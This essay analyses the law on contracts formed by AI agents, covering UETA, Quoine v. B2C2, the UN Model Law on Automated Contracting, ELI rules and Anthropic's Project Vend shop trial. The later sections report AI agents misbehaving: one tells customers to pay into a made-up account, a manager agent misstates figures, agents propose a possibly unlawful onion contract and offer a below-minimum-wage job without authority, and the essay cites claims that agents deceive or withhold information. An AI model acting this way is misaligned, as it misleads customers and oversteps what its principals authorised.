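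The generous reading can work when the shopping assistant is the retailer's own. If a customer mistakenly asks that assistant for 22 printers, she has made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and section 10 may well protect her. The reading is difficult to extend to an assistant from an independent company, because the person entitled to notice and to the returned goods is the one whose electronic agent the customer was dealing with. She would have to send the printers to a software company that never sold them to her.

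Stern and Greenwood's advice to let customers review purchases before they become final is still sensible, but providers should not assume that section 10 would protect customers without that review. Someone who shops by hand has a statutory right to undo certain mistakes, but loses it by delegating the shopping to an AI agent. If the seller's site shows a confirmation screen, the agent will probably click through it. UETA excludes the main payment rules, so any protection attached to the customer's card or bank transfer comes from other law.

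### Programs that learn

In their comment on the definition of electronic agent, the drafters assumed that a program can act only within its preset instructions, but wrote that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 article by Allen and Widdison, *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, on computers that could learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. If that happened, the drafters wrote, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

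The definition is naturally read as broad enough to cover such programs. The drafters held users responsible because a tool "has no independent volition of its own", but they did not explain whether that reason would still apply to these programs.

Most lawyers writing about today's AI agents think the definition fits them. Baker McKenzie says E-SIGN's version "seems broad enough", and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that UETA's wording is technology-neutral. Proskauer is more cautious, for two reasons, and says only that the definition "arguably" fits.

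An AI agent might become capable enough that a court would regard some of its actions as the result of its own intent. DeMott would not accept this as a reason to treat the agent differently, because in her view, as Mik reports it, a tool's capacity to operate independently is legally irrelevant. The statutory definition also supports treating the agent no differently, since it depends on whether a human reviewed the action. A language model that orders printers unsupervised meets that definition as well as the simplest stock program did in 1999.

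Proskauer's other, more serious doubt is about section 14, under which the intention behind a machine's contract comes from its "programming and use", as if these always agreed. A developer might program an agent to favour a particular retailer even when that retailer's prices are worse for the user. Programming and use can also conflict even when the developer is loyal to the user. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for "two boxes of 101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The user clearly meant two boxes, and nobody at the developer intended an order for 101 of anything.

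In these cases, calling the program an electronic agent makes the contract between user and shop harder to attack, but neither statute gives the user a claim against the developer. Proskauer expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service. Makers of early AI devices generally used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products did, and even asked users to cover claims arising from their use. The statutes do not stop developers from writing such terms, and they do not require anyone to monitor an agent or be able to switch it off. Although they give the operator of an automated shop a reason to add a confirmation screen, they give the developer of a buyer's agent hardly any.

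### Attempts at revision

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA, does not appear to be revising the act's electronic-agent rules. Its announcement *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees* (2026) lists no project on UETA. Its *Study Committees* page lists a group on state governments' use of AI, but none on contracts made by AI agents. The nearest project is a fast-track review, with the American Law Institute, of who bears the losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers. That review may not help the printer firm, because an AI agent that misreads an honest instruction has not committed fraud.

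State legislatures can amend their own versions. In March 2026, Rhode Island senators introduced a bill to do so, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to State Affairs and Government* (2026). According to FastDemocracy's summary of *SB 2965* (2026), the bill would let a party insist on receiving a written copy in English or Spanish before signing electronically. It would amend the section on written information and does not address electronic agents.

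Members of Congress have proposed going further, but little has become law. Ungovr's *United States*, a tracker of AI legislation, listed no enacted federal law in its category for agents acting on behalf of users as of mid-2026. The only proposal listed there was a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and wants the agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve first. Such a rule could cover an agent that favours one retailer at its user's expense, which UETA and E-SIGN do not address. It would be less useful to the owner of 101 two-packs of dog food, whose agent was loyal but misunderstood its instructions.

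## Quoine v. B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade

UETA leaves most mistakes to ordinary contract law, which often depends on what the other side knew. In Quoine v. B2C2, Singapore's courts had to decide what a trading firm knew when its program had made the contracts close to midnight with no human watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, meaning it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter placed these offers, using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter, which stopped placing offers to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. The Quoter's warning messages were off, so Quoine did not find out.

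Over the next six days, the remaining orders dwindled. Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange continually estimated the cost of buying that ether back at the prices on offer. With so few offers left, it calculated that their collateral was too low, and late on April 19 it automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available. It paid about 0.04 bitcoin per ether at first, then up to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 p.m., with no cheaper offers left, it accepted offers of about 10 bitcoin per ether from a program run by B2C2, an English trading firm.

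That price was a fallback. B2C2's program normally worked from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote nearly all of it, added a "deep price" so that the program could keep running if there were too few orders. He set it at 10 bitcoin in June 2016, after earlier using 50 and, before that, a number close to infinity. He testified that the price had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

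B2C2 sold about 309 ether for more than 3,000 bitcoin. At the usual rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. At the dollar rates in B2C2's own software, it sold roughly $15,000 of ether for $3.7 million of bitcoin. Pulsar's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange did not check whether customers could afford these forced purchases.

Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day, although its terms said a filled order was "irreversible", and B2C2 sued.

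In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 and breached a trust over the bitcoin in B2C2's account. He refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much, and left damages for a later hearing. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the contract ruling by four judges to one but found no trust. A trust would have protected B2C2 if Quoine had gone bankrupt, since a bankrupt's other creditors generally cannot take assets held on trust.

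Both courts treated the trades as contracts between B2C2 and the two customers. Quoine had argued, citing Scholz among others, that the law should treat trading programs as legal agents. Thorley declined to rule on that and compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender. Quoine also pointed to a risk statement on its website that reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but both courts held that merely posting it had not changed the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the customers had made a mistake. The Court of Appeal assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on a mistake in contracts it was not a party to.

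### Unilateral mistake

Under the objective test, people normally have to keep the bargains they appeared to make. Unilateral mistake is an exception for cases where one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knew it. Singapore law has two versions:

- At common law, the other side must actually have known of the mistake, or have shut its eyes to the obvious. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed.
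- In equity, a body of rules that developed to soften the common law, it is enough that the other side should have known, but it must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning that it stands until a court sets it aside. The court can refuse to do so in order to protect innocent third parties.

English courts seem to doubt that the equitable version exists.

In the leading Singapore case, from 2005, a website called Digilandmall.com listed printers at the wrong price. One buyer realised the offer was too good to be true and told his friends, who also bought some. The court found that the buyers actually knew of the mistake. It added that deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake could be improper enough for a court to intervene in equity.

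The mistake generally has to concern the terms of the contract, not the background to it. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. That mistake alone was not enough to free him from the contract, even if the farmer knew of it. The farmer had to know that the trainer thought the contract promised old oats.

The printer buyers had seen the price before they ordered, but nobody saw B2C2's price until after the trades. B2C2 argued that only its knowledge at the moment of contracting counted, and it had none when the trades were made at 11:52 p.m. Low and Mik, in a comment that the Court of Appeal discussed, objected that this would exempt anyone who trades by program from the doctrine, "however egregious the mistake". But they also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. Quoine suggested asking what the parties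 would have known if they had met on the floor of an exchange that night. Thorley and the majority on appeal rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting.

### The programmer's state of mind

The majority, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, looked instead at what the programmer knew. B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. A court could therefore trace the price the program offered back to the programmer's decision and ask why he had made it. The majority considered knowledge gained at any time from the writing of the program until the contract formed, because someone may learn of a mistake after the program is written and leave it running to profit from the mistake. For that reason, the majority also counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm".

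The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his price, and whether he acted to take advantage of that. This test partly answers the Nostradamus objection, because it does not require a programmer to foresee the particular failure. The court accepted Thorley's findings that Boonen had thought a trade at the deep price unlikely, had not considered in any detail what might cause one, and had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 in a volatile market. Thorley called the programming opportunistic but not sinister.

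The majority also held that the customers had not been mistaken about a term. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers had only assumed that the exchange would not fail, much as the trainer assumed that his oats were old. The judges thought this alone might defeat the common-law defence. A later court could therefore give less weight to what they said about programmers.

The majority said that a contract formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, and they looked at earlier events only to find out what the programmer knew. Clifford Chance (2021) seems to misread the judgment in criticising the majority for the "apparently nonsensical conclusion" that the contracts were made when the programs were set running.

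A better criticism is that the rule rewards programmers for not thinking about other people's mistakes. In principle, equity deals with this by asking what the programmer should have known. But Thorley asked what a reasonable person would have known in Boonen's exact position, with Boonen's reasons and motives. He had already found Boonen's thinking rational, so he thought he could not also find that Boonen should have known.

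Quoine, however, could easily have protected itself. Thorley listed seven errors or omissions, including the lack of a price limit on forced purchases and the lack of a clause letting Quoine reverse abnormal trades. Quoine added such a clause that September. The majority saw no reason to give the parties a final chance to reject their trades when they had not bargained for one.

### Lord Mance's dissent

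Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with the majority on most points, including that the customers' mistake was not really about a term and that the trades were therefore not void at common law. But he thought the mistake was fundamental enough for a court to set the trades aside in equity.

Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have attributed it to anything but a major error. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see at once that nothing in the wider market explained the price. His email about a "database breakdown" showed that he had drawn the obvious conclusion, that there had been an error. The majority discounted the email because he wrote it after the trades, but Mance considered it key evidence and found it curious that Thorley's judgment had left it out.

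Mance thought the majority's test was the artificial one. Since Boonen could not have foreseen this particular failure, the test in effect required Quoine to prove that he expected every trade at the deep price to be a mistake. It left out the state of the market at the time, which people usually rely on to recognise a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and using them should not mean accepting the results of an obvious malfunction.

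He also replied to several objections:

- Quoine had been careless, but not so careless as to justify giving B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. The same thing could also happen without any fault, for instance if a mouse ate through a cable.
- Better contract terms could have prevented the dispute, but that is also true of many cases of misrepresentation and duress, in which courts still give relief.
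- Innocent buyers might have acquired the bitcoin before anyone noticed, but equity could protect them. B2C2's program had in fact sold nearly a third of it before the reversal, but nobody argued that this prevented relief.
- B2C2 had not behaved badly in bringing the trades about, but it was unconscionable to keep the proceeds once the error was obvious. He compared B2C2 to a car buyer who had insisted on keeping a valuable number plate that came with the car by mistake.

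Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to pay 250 times the market price. His test would be less predictable for smaller errors. Other users' programs sold ether that night for up to 1 bitcoin, about 25 times the usual price, and it is less clear what should happen to those trades.

### When nobody wrote the behaviour

Thorley ruled only on deterministic programs and expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, argues that this leaves a gap. A neural network that keeps learning after its release may respond differently to the same input, and even its programmers may not be able to explain why. But Tan counts a network as deterministic if its internal settings are fixed after training.

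Developers usually fix those settings in the language models behind today's AI agents, although the software often adds some randomness when it chooses words. If a developer removed the randomness, the printer agent would order 1,000 printers every time it received the same input. It would then be deterministic in Tan's sense, but this would not help a court much, because nobody chose the number 1,000. In B2C2's case, the judges could trace the price to a number that Boonen had chosen. The Court of Appeal used "deterministic" to mean both that a program's output is repeatable and that the program does just what its programmer told it to do, but an AI agent can have the first property without the second.

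Another problem is that the programmer may not work for the firm that uses the program. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's. The printer firm bought its agent from a developer whose engineers may never have heard of the firm or the seller, and it would be strange for the firm's rights to depend on what those engineers were thinking. Because the majority referred to the person running the algorithm, a court could look instead at the firm's own instructions and any warnings it received. But a firm uses an AI agent so that it need not follow each deal, and it will often know nothing useful.

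According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Yeo has suggested adapting agency law for AI that learns, with the programmer as principal. This approach would work for B2C2, where the programmer and user were on the same side. But if applied literally to the printer agent, it would make the developer the buyer.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents are no longer accurately described as machines that simply respond to their programming, since they can deceive people and strategically withhold information. Suppose the firm's agent notices that a seller has left a zero off a price, says nothing and buys. If a human purchasing clerk did this, the law would normally treat the firm as knowing what the clerk knew. Under the majority's rule, the firm might not be treated as knowing about the error. The article cites Ayres and Balkin, who argue that the law can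 apply objective standards to the actions of AI agents that lack intentions. Mance's test already takes a similar approach.

Commentators disagree about how much *Quoine* settles. A commentary on JD Supra uses it to illustrate that the common law can usually cope with contracts made by software. The law firm Wiggin, summarising the Law Commission's 2025 paper, lists proof of knowledge among the difficulties that autonomous AI creates. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English private law can generally resolve claims over unintended harm from AI. But *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the taskforce left open how liability works for agents that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Legislators can avoid the need to prove what a programmer was thinking. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting does this with a rule on reliance, and Delaware's draft law does it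 with presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends.

### A seller's agent that notices the mistake

Suppose the printer seller also uses an AI agent. Its records show that the buying firm has 90 employees and has never ordered more than 100 printers. The agent writes in its log that the order for 1,000 is probably a mistake, then confirms it because its instructions are to accept any order the warehouse can fill. Nobody reads the log until the printers have shipped.

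The firm has one advantage over Quoine's customers. Its agent did not follow the firm's instructions on quantity, which is a term of the contract. Thorley asked whether a party was mistaken about the terms on which its program would contract, and this firm thought its agent would order 100.

The firm would have difficulty proving that the seller knew. *Law at the Speed of AI* reads *Quoine* as requiring the knowledge of a human or a legal person, not of an algorithm, so the log entry would not count by itself. The firm would have to show that whoever set up the seller's agent expected mistaken orders and meant to profit from them, or that someone at the seller saw a warning in time and let the order through. The seller would probably lose if a manager had told the agent to confirm oversized orders before customers could correct them. A manager who switched off the warnings to avoid awkward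 questions might be deliberately ignoring the obvious. But if the manager never thought about the problem, the firm would probably have to pay for all 1,000 printers.

The result is odd because, in the *Digilandmall* case, the court said that deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake could be improper. Under the majority's rule, the agent's silence doesn't count as anyone at the seller keeping quiet. The rule also gives the seller little reason to have the agent send such orders to a human, since a human who read the warning would give the seller the knowledge the firm needs to prove.

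Under Mance's test, the log would be useful evidence of what a reasonable seller would have concluded. The firm would still have a harder case than Quoine did, because $200 was a normal price and the seller would make only its usual profit on the extra printers. If the firm had 5,000 employees, the seller could plausibly say it thought the firm was replacing all its printers. The firm would also need to complain quickly, since Mance relied on nobody having suggested that undoing the trades would harm B2C2.

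An American court might reach Mance's result without changing the law. *I, Contract* (Giancaspro, 2023) considers how the Restatement (Second) of Contracts applies to contracts driven by AI. A seller's reason to know of the mistake can be enough to meet the Restatement's test, even if the seller did not behave improperly. A court could well find that a seller has reason to know what is written in its own log.

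## The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

If the printer firm and the seller are in different countries, the firm's chance of getting out of the order for 1,000 printers may depend on which country's law applies. A Singapore court would look mainly at what the seller's programmer knew, while an American court could ask what the seller had reason to know. The United Nations wrote the Model Law on Automated Contracting to give countries common rules for contracts made by software.

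A model law is a text that legislatures can enact, adapt or ignore, as American states could with UETA. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) published this one with a guide to enactment that explains each article. By 2024, more than 90 countries had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce.

The project grew out of a 2018 proposal by Czechia that UNCITRAL's staff follow legal developments on AI and on "smart contracts", programs that can carry out a contract automatically. In 2022 and 2023, a working group of national delegates spent three sessions on a set of principles, which the staff then rewrote as articles. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) describes an imaginary "smart warehouse" that the delegates used to focus their discussion. Its owner licenses software from other companies to predict stock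 levels and order more goods from suppliers.

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law by consensus on July 11, 2024. On December 4, the UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote. The resolution recommends that all countries consider the Model Law favourably when they write laws on electronic commerce.

No country is known to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2026) lists the countries that have adopted its texts, but the September edition does not yet cover the Model Law, so an early enactment could have been missed. Some countries may enact it through a Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on a Canadian legal site, describes that law as a way to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

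Like the American statutes, article 5 of the Model Law prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what the software did. But the Model Law expressly covers programs whose output is unpredictable, so nobody has to extend a definition written for the software of 1999. It also covers any system "capable" of acting without necessary human review. The printer agent would therefore probably qualify even if a manager approved each order, whereas under UETA it probably would not count as an electronic agent for those purchases.

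### Attribution under article 7

Article 7 decides whose action it was when a system sends an order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. That person cannot deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

The agreed procedure can be in a contract between two businesses or in the rules of a platform that both use. For instance, the printer firm and its usual supplier could agree that any order from a particular account counts as the firm's.

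Without such an agreement, a court has to identify the user. In its earlier texts, UNCITRAL assumed that a party ran its own system or had someone run it on the party's behalf. In the Model Law, it assumes that other companies often design and operate these systems and that the parties have limited control over them. According to the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the system's action. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action itself, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties.

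The firm is almost certainly the printer agent's user, because it put the agent to work, told it what to buy and would receive the printers. This is so even if the agent runs on its developer's servers and the developer controls most of how it works. It also does not matter that nobody at the firm knew what the agent was doing at each step.

The same reasoning applies to an online marketplace that provides one program to negotiate for both buyers and sellers. The marketplace operates the program and may earn a commission on every sale, but that does not make it a party to the sales. Each offer belongs to the buyer or seller who used the program to make it.

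The factors can conflict. If the developer had secretly tuned the printer agent to place large orders in return for a commission, control and benefit would both partly support attributing the order to the developer. A court would probably still attribute it to the firm, because otherwise the developer would be treated as having ordered 1,000 printers it has no use for.

Article 7 leaves agency law in place, so a contract may bind someone other than the user. If the firm hired a purchasing company that ran the AI agent, article 7 might attribute the order to the purchasing company. Agency law would then determine whether the order bound the firm.

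The drafting history counts against the firm if it argues that it used the agent for the purpose of buying 100 printers, so an order for 1,000 was not "for that purpose". UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024) records a proposal to tie the purpose to the specific action. Critics called this circular and saw no need to review each action, because all the relevant ones served the goal of automated contracting. The rule on unexpected outcomes also counts against the firm's argument.

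### The options the drafters rejected

An early version of the Model Law attributed a system's output to its "operator", defined as the person who controls the system and benefits from it. Some delegates wanted to require both, because otherwise a hacker who seized the printer agent might become the buyer. Others pointed out that a hacker could benefit too. Control was also a poor test for platforms, which keep control of systems that other people use to trade. In 2024 UNCITRAL considered attributing actions to the person "on whose behalf the system is used", but that wording could be confused with agency law.

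The printer firm would have preferred another rejected option, an exception for businesses that had taken all reasonable measures to prevent an erroneous output. Opponents replied that errors were a matter for the law of mistake, and that automated contracts should not get an exception that other contracts lack. They also argued that a clear rule would give businesses a reason to prevent errors.

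That last argument applies to the firm, which could cap spending on its agent's card, but it does little to settle the developer's responsibility. The Model Law does not govern the relationship between a user and the system's supplier, so the firm keeps any claim it has against the developer under other law but gains no new one.

The drafters also considered requiring businesses to disclose information about their automated systems, but left this to other laws. Some delegates saw transparency as mainly a matter for regulators. The Model Law also does not require anyone to supervise a system, although it allows other laws to do so.

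Software cannot be a party to a contract under the drafters' approach. In the guide, they call automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality", although the articles do not mention personality. They avoided the word "autonomous" and wrote about a system's "actions" instead of its "decisions" so as not to imply that software has a will.

Some delegates were less sure, and in 2022 one asked whether AI might create a new type of legal relationship beyond what the original programmer intended. Others supported the idea. Delegates also argued that attribution worked for automated systems, but that autonomous systems also needed a rule for their decision-making process. The reply was that such systems do not decide anything, and that the real concern might be how to determine a party's state of mind.

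This reply is reasonable on the question of who is bound, but the drafters also left out a rule on state of mind. They had considered letting courts look at how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, much as the majority did in *Quoine*, but decided that national laws varied too much and left the matter to judges.

Article 7 also assumes that somebody is using the system. If an AI agent keeps trading after the company that deployed it has dissolved, the article does not identify anyone to answer for the agent's orders.

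### Unexpected actions under article 8

Article 8 deals with what each side expected or knew, but countries can leave it out. Many delegates thought the existing law of mistake was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. UNCITRAL accepts in the guide that article 8 departs from its usual practice of applying the same law to a contract however the parties made it. The article is optional as a compromise, so two countries could both enact the Model Law and still treat the printer order differently.

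Where article 8 applies, the seller may not rely on what the firm's agent did if both of these are true:

- The firm could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

The article covers surprising results from systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and interference by outsiders. It does not cover a person's typing mistakes.

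Suppose the seller has never dealt with the firm before, so an order for 1,000 printers at the normal price gives it no reason for suspicion. Article 7 attributes the order to the firm, and article 8 does not help the firm because the seller could not have known about the mistake. The firm owes $200,000 unless it has a defence under national law.

Now suppose that a manager at the seller saw the order, remembered that the buyer has only 90 employees, and guessed that the quantity was wrong before confirming the order. The seller clearly had the knowledge that article 8 requires. But the article also requires that the buyer could not reasonably have expected such an order, which is an objective test. A warning from the developer that the agent sometimes misreads quantities would count against the buyer, although the drafters recognise that users may not understand technical information. As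 people learn more about the mistakes AI agents make, it will become harder to call any of them unexpected. In an extreme case, a seller who knew about a mistake could enforce the order because the buyer should have expected it. National rules on mistake could still prevent this.

A court is unlikely to hold that a business should expect ten times the number it asked for, so the firm would probably succeed against the seller who knew.

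The seller could not then use the order to claim $200,000. According to the guide, article 8 can defeat either the claim that a contract exists or only the claim that it contains a particular term. A court would probably have to reject the whole order, because nothing in article 8 lets the court rewrite an order for 1,000 printers as one for 100. The article also does not settle who pays to send the printers back. Since it restricts only the seller, the firm might be able to insist on all 1,000 printers if their price had risen.

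Article 8 is easier to satisfy than Singapore's rules on mistake, because it applies if the seller should have known of the mistake, even if the seller did not behave unconscionably. This could matter if the seller's own AI agent had noted the probable mistake in a log that nobody read, although the Model Law has no rule on whether a business is treated as knowing what its software has recorded. Article 8 also does not specify when the seller must have known, so it is unclear what happens if the manager reads the log after confirming the order but before shipping.

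The parties can also agree that article 8 will not apply. A seller could put this in its standard terms, and the firm's agent might accept them without anyone at the firm reading them.

### The European rules for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for European law, has model rules on AI shopping assistants that would protect consumers more than the Model Law would. Its members adopted them on April 15, 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Like the Model Law, these rules have no legal force unless a legislature enacts them. But they also cover the assistant's design, the contract under which the consumer obtains it, and the supplier's liability to third parties, according to *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*.

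The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main provisions. Suppliers must let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Other articles cover conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the consumer could not reasonably have expected them.

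These rules would help the woman whose AI agent bought 22 printers when she had asked for two, and who had no special right under UETA to undo the purchase. She could argue that the purchase should not be attributed to her. Under the Model Law it would be attributed to her, so she would have to rely on article 8, which would help her only if the seller had reason to notice the error.

At the webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, was concerned about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also questioned whether the rules really treat assistants as tools, since parts of the rules resemble agency law. Both Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, thought that some of the obligations might discourage innovation. Marie Jull Sørensen, who helped draft the rules, stressed their transparency, accountability and consumer safeguards.

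The discussion also covered whether suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk, which may be a better answer to Tang. A supplier can add a confirmation screen for all its customers at once, while a shop can do little about a program it did not build. But if the shop has to take back 22 printers, the supplier has a reason to add the screen only if someone can make the supplier pay for the shop's loss.

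### Draft contract terms for businesses

Businesses need not wait for legislation, because articles 7 and 8 both give way to the parties' own agreement. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are writing model terms for such agreements, in a project that runs until March 2027, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. The terms for businesses exist only as a working draft of May 28, 2026, which the institute has not approved or adopted. Its authors, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer three definitions of an "unexpected outcome":

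- **The contract's limits:** The action falls outside the parameters or purposes in the parties' contract. The order for 1,000 printers would qualify if the contract capped orders at 150.
- **Reasonable expectations:** The parties could not reasonably have expected the action, given the type of system and its purposes. The order would probably qualify.
- **The user's settings:** The action deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The firm's instruction to buy 100 printers might be enough.

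The draft then offers four ways to deal with such an outcome. In one, the firm is automatically released from the order. In another, it is released only if it promptly tells the seller that it does not want to be bound. A third also lets the firm choose to keep the order. The weakest lets the firm object and ask the seller to review the order with it, but the seller can refuse to release the firm.

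Unlike article 8, these options don't depend on what the seller knew. If the contract used the definition based on the user's settings and released the firm automatically, an innocent seller could ship 1,000 printers and lose the sale because of an instruction it had never seen. A careful seller would insist on the definition based on the contract's limits, because both sides can read those limits in advance.

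The draft also makes the firm partly responsible for its software. Each business promises that its system's settings match the limits in the contract, so a firm that forgot to enter the 150-printer cap would be in breach. The parties can also list the systems they allow. Under one option, a firm that used an unlisted system would be bound by that system's actions and would have to compensate the seller for any resulting loss.

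For one-off purchases, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner suggest that a marketplace could put terms like these in the rules all its users accept.

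## AI agents that buy and sell: trial results and the allocation of losses

In early 2026, few AI agents were completing purchases on their own. *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* (Zerbo, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, was not yet seeing a meaningful number of such purchases. The consultancy Bain & Company thinks agents could account for 15 to 25 percent of American online sales by 2030.

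Some of the most detailed evidence of how agents handle deals comes from a small shop in San Francisco. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set it up in its office there in 2025 with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company.

### A shop run by Claude

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. An agent called Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, but nobody told Claudius that the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

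Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's instructions, which included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Software can't legally own a vending machine or go bankrupt, so the shop's debts would have fallen on the companies behind it. Claudius was also told that it had room for about 30 of each product and should not order far more. This was the kind of quantity limit the printer firm needed, but it was only a sentence in a prompt, and its wording alone would not have blocked a larger order.

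Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop run by its AI agent, Claudius, lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, without checking what they cost, and the shop's worst loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items. After one employee questioned offering a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

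Most of these were bad bargains, not mistakes in the legal sense. The customers agreed to the price Claudius set, so an ordinary shop would probably have had to honour it, unless the price was so low that the customer must have suspected an error. Claudius made a different kind of mistake when it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A customer who did so would have a good argument that they had paid, because the business, as in *Moffatt*, would find it hard to disown what its software told customers.

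### An AI manager and an onion contract

Anthropic tried again with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and published the results in a second *Project Vend* report (December 2025). Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could check suppliers' prices in a web browser. Few weeks now ended in a loss, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

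It is hard to say how much of this was due to the better models, because Anthropic changed the tools and instructions at the same time. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius research a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Claudius still could not pay for anything without checking with a human first, so the second phase is better evidence of how an agent sells and makes promises than of how it spends.

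Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. In one message it misstated the gap between the shop's revenue and its target by $63.55. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A firm that has one AI agent approve another's orders may therefore get less protection than it expects.

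The two agents nearly made an unlawful contract. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than the agreed price. If they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

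The act's text targets onion futures made on an exchange or under its rules, so a private deal between an office shop and an engineer might not have been covered. But neither agent had raised the deal's legality, and it failed only because a colleague happened to know about the act. If the deal had gone ahead and been illegal, a court would probably have refused to enforce it, and any penalty would have fallen on the people or companies running the shop.

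Claudius also tried to hire a security guard. After an employee reported shoplifting, it offered that employee the job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. Under agency law, that warning would also have affected any claim by the would-be guard, because a person who knows that an agent lacks authority cannot rely on its apparent authority. Without the warning, the claim would have depended on what Anthropic had done to suggest that Claudius could hire people, which was presumably very little.

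Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions as a friend who wants to be nice would. The developer also employed the customers in this trial, so nobody had much reason to dispute the losses. A shopkeeper who licensed the same agent would have paid for the free tungsten cubes, even if the developer's training had caused the giveaways.

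The models in both phases are well behind today's best, so the trial is a poor guide to how often a current agent would make these mistakes. Even if these mistakes become rare, someone will still have to bear the losses they cause.

### Who pays for the wrong purchase

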